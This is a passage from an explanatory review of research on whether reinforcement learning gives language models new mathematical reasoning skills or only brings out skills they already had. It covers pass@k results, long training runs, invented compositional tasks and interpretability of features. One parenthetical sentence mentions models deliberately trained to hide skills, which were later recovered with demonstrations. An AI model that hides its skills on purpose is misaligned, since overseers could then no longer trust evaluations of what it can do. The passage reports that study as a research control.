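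Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get round this with a small amount of help from a stronger model. They first sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. In each round they chose ten problems it had solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and fine-tuned it on the stronger model's worked solutions to them. Then they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran three rounds on each of five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

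Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the version with teacher solutions raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models. So models can learn to solve problems they had not solved in 256 attempts, and a few dozen worked solutions helped start the process.

The gain at 256 attempts suggests that training added skill. But a few dozen solutions contain little mathematics, and the teacher was told to check its work and try several approaches, which are habits more than knowledge. The solutions may instead have brought out skill that the model already had but had not shown even in 256 attempts. If so, pass@256 is a poor measure of hidden skill.

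### Training for longer

Critics of Yue and colleagues objected early on that short runs on small models are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Later work on both sides of the debate cites it as the main counterexample.

Du and colleagues found a modest effect of the same kind. Their short run seemed to stop improving because the training schedule had shrunk the updates almost to nothing. When they continued for another 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, accuracy under the checker that ignores format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Their scores all fit a test of 120 problems, so the gain is 13 problems, a suggestive result at a little under two standard errors. Over the same training, the share of answers in the required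 wrapper rose from 10.8% to 98.3%, so even the long run improved format much more than mathematical accuracy.

In the largest experiment of this type, *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with a trillion parameters. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the model becomes able to solve a wider range of problems, and a much longer "sharpening" phase, in which it solves problems within that range more reliably. If this is right, Yue and colleagues and their critics may have been looking at different parts of the same process.

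The training recipe probably matters here. Instead of standard clipping, Tang and colleagues used a rule that limits how strongly training pushes a token's probability up or down but never removes the push, because the words that begin careful reasoning are very rare in a base model's output and need a strong push to become common. They also weighted the loss so that longer correct answers counted for more. Even so, they write that the first phase "unlocks dormant pathways", which sounds like elicitation. A model this large has also seen a great deal in pretraining, and further training may elicit more of it.

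### Skills made of smaller skills

With real mathematics problems, nobody can be sure that a model lacked a skill before training. Researchers can get closer to certainty with invented tasks. (The opposite control also exists: in 2024, experimenters deliberately trained models to hide skills and then recovered them with a few demonstrations.)

Zhilin Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, invented four systems of symbols, each with its own rule for combining two elements. In one, the elements are steps forwards or backwards along a line, with the distance written in base seven and then encoded as letters. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems that each required one combination, then tested them on chains of two to five combinations, which never appeared in training.

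Their explanation is that moderate improvements on single steps compound over a chain of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets a chain of M steps right with probability pᴹ. With p at 0.3, a five-step chain succeeds 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training on single steps raises p to 0.7, the same chain succeeds 17% of the time (0.7⁵), about 70 times as often.

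The researchers counted a problem as out of reach if the untrained model failed all 128 attempts at it, and as solvable if the trained model succeeded at least 12.5% of the time. Training made 22.6% of the out-of-reach problems solvable, with an average success rate of about 60% on those problems. The models' success rates on whole chains also correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training made some of the Llama and Gemma models worse at single steps they had already mastered.

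I̶t is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model do reliably what it could not do in any practical sense before.

The claim that the skill was absent is weaker. A model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of no success in 128 attempts, but a 92% chance of at least one in 1,024. With the larger number of attempts Yue and colleagues used, many of these "new" skills would count as present from the start. A model may also know something about all four systems, because under the unusual notation they are whole-number addition, addition modulo 26, the cancelling of opposite moves, and the turns of a Rubik's cube.

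### New features inside the model

One might try to settle the matter by looking inside the network for features that exist only after training. Du and colleagues designed their method partly for this. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from the untrained model and every saved stage of training, so a feature that appeared halfway through would be inactive at first and active later.

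Reinforcement learning mostly changed the strength of features the model already had. The features active before and after training overlapped by 72%, and about ten accounted for most of the change. The model needs a small group of features for arithmetic. Switching these off in the trained model lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while switching off a comparable group of formatting features had almost no effect. The untrained model had the same arithmetic features, but they faded as it wrote instead of staying active as they did in the trained model. Forcing them on in the untrained model recovered only about six of the roughly 34 points that reinforcement learning had added.

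The paper also announces a synthetic test, with features known in advance, of whether reinforcement learning can create a new feature, but gives no result from it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* likewise reports changes in how strongly features respond. Easy training problems strengthened features for answering directly and weakened those for deliberate reasoning, while medium-difficulty problems strengthened features for calculation and multi-step reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that training can create a reasoning feature from nothing.

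### Telling elicitation from creation in practice

The proposal by Li and Liu turns on a model's accessible support, their name for what it can practically produce before training. They distinguish four situations:

- The model already does the thing reliably, and training only stabilises it.
- The model does it rarely, and training makes it common.
- Ordinary sampling almost never gets there, because the route passes through several unlikely steps in a row. Search, tools or rewards for partial progress may be needed to reach it.
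- The behaviour is out of reach altogether, and only new information can supply it.

They count the first two as elicitation. Creation starts with the third, where training has to change how the model finds answers as well as how often it gives them.

Under this scheme, Du and colleagues' 29 problems fall in the first or second situation, as do most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured. Cai and colleagues' gains at 256 attempts look like the third, with the teacher's solutions as the outside help. Five-step chains of invented symbols are harder to place because each step was within the model's reach but the whole chain usually was not.

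That difficulty comes from the proposal itself. Li and Liu describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea rather than a quantity with one correct estimate. They say it depends on the model, the sampling method, the checker and the computing budget, and they don't set a number of attempts. A five-step chain that succeeds 0.24% of the time therefore belongs to the second situation for a researcher who samples 1,024 answers and to the third for one who stops at 128.

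Researchers can still apply the proposal if they fix those choices before training. They could sample the untrained model several hundred times per problem, using more than one prompt and the opening words that work best for it, on problems written after its training data ended. They would then read the reasoning written out in the rare successes. If the untrained model solves a problem this way, training that makes the success common is elicitation. If it doesn't, they can conclude only that the skill was out of reach in that many attempts. On AIME, the number of useful attempts is limited, because somewhere between 256 and 1,024 attempts, blind guessing alone begins to solve a large share of the problems.
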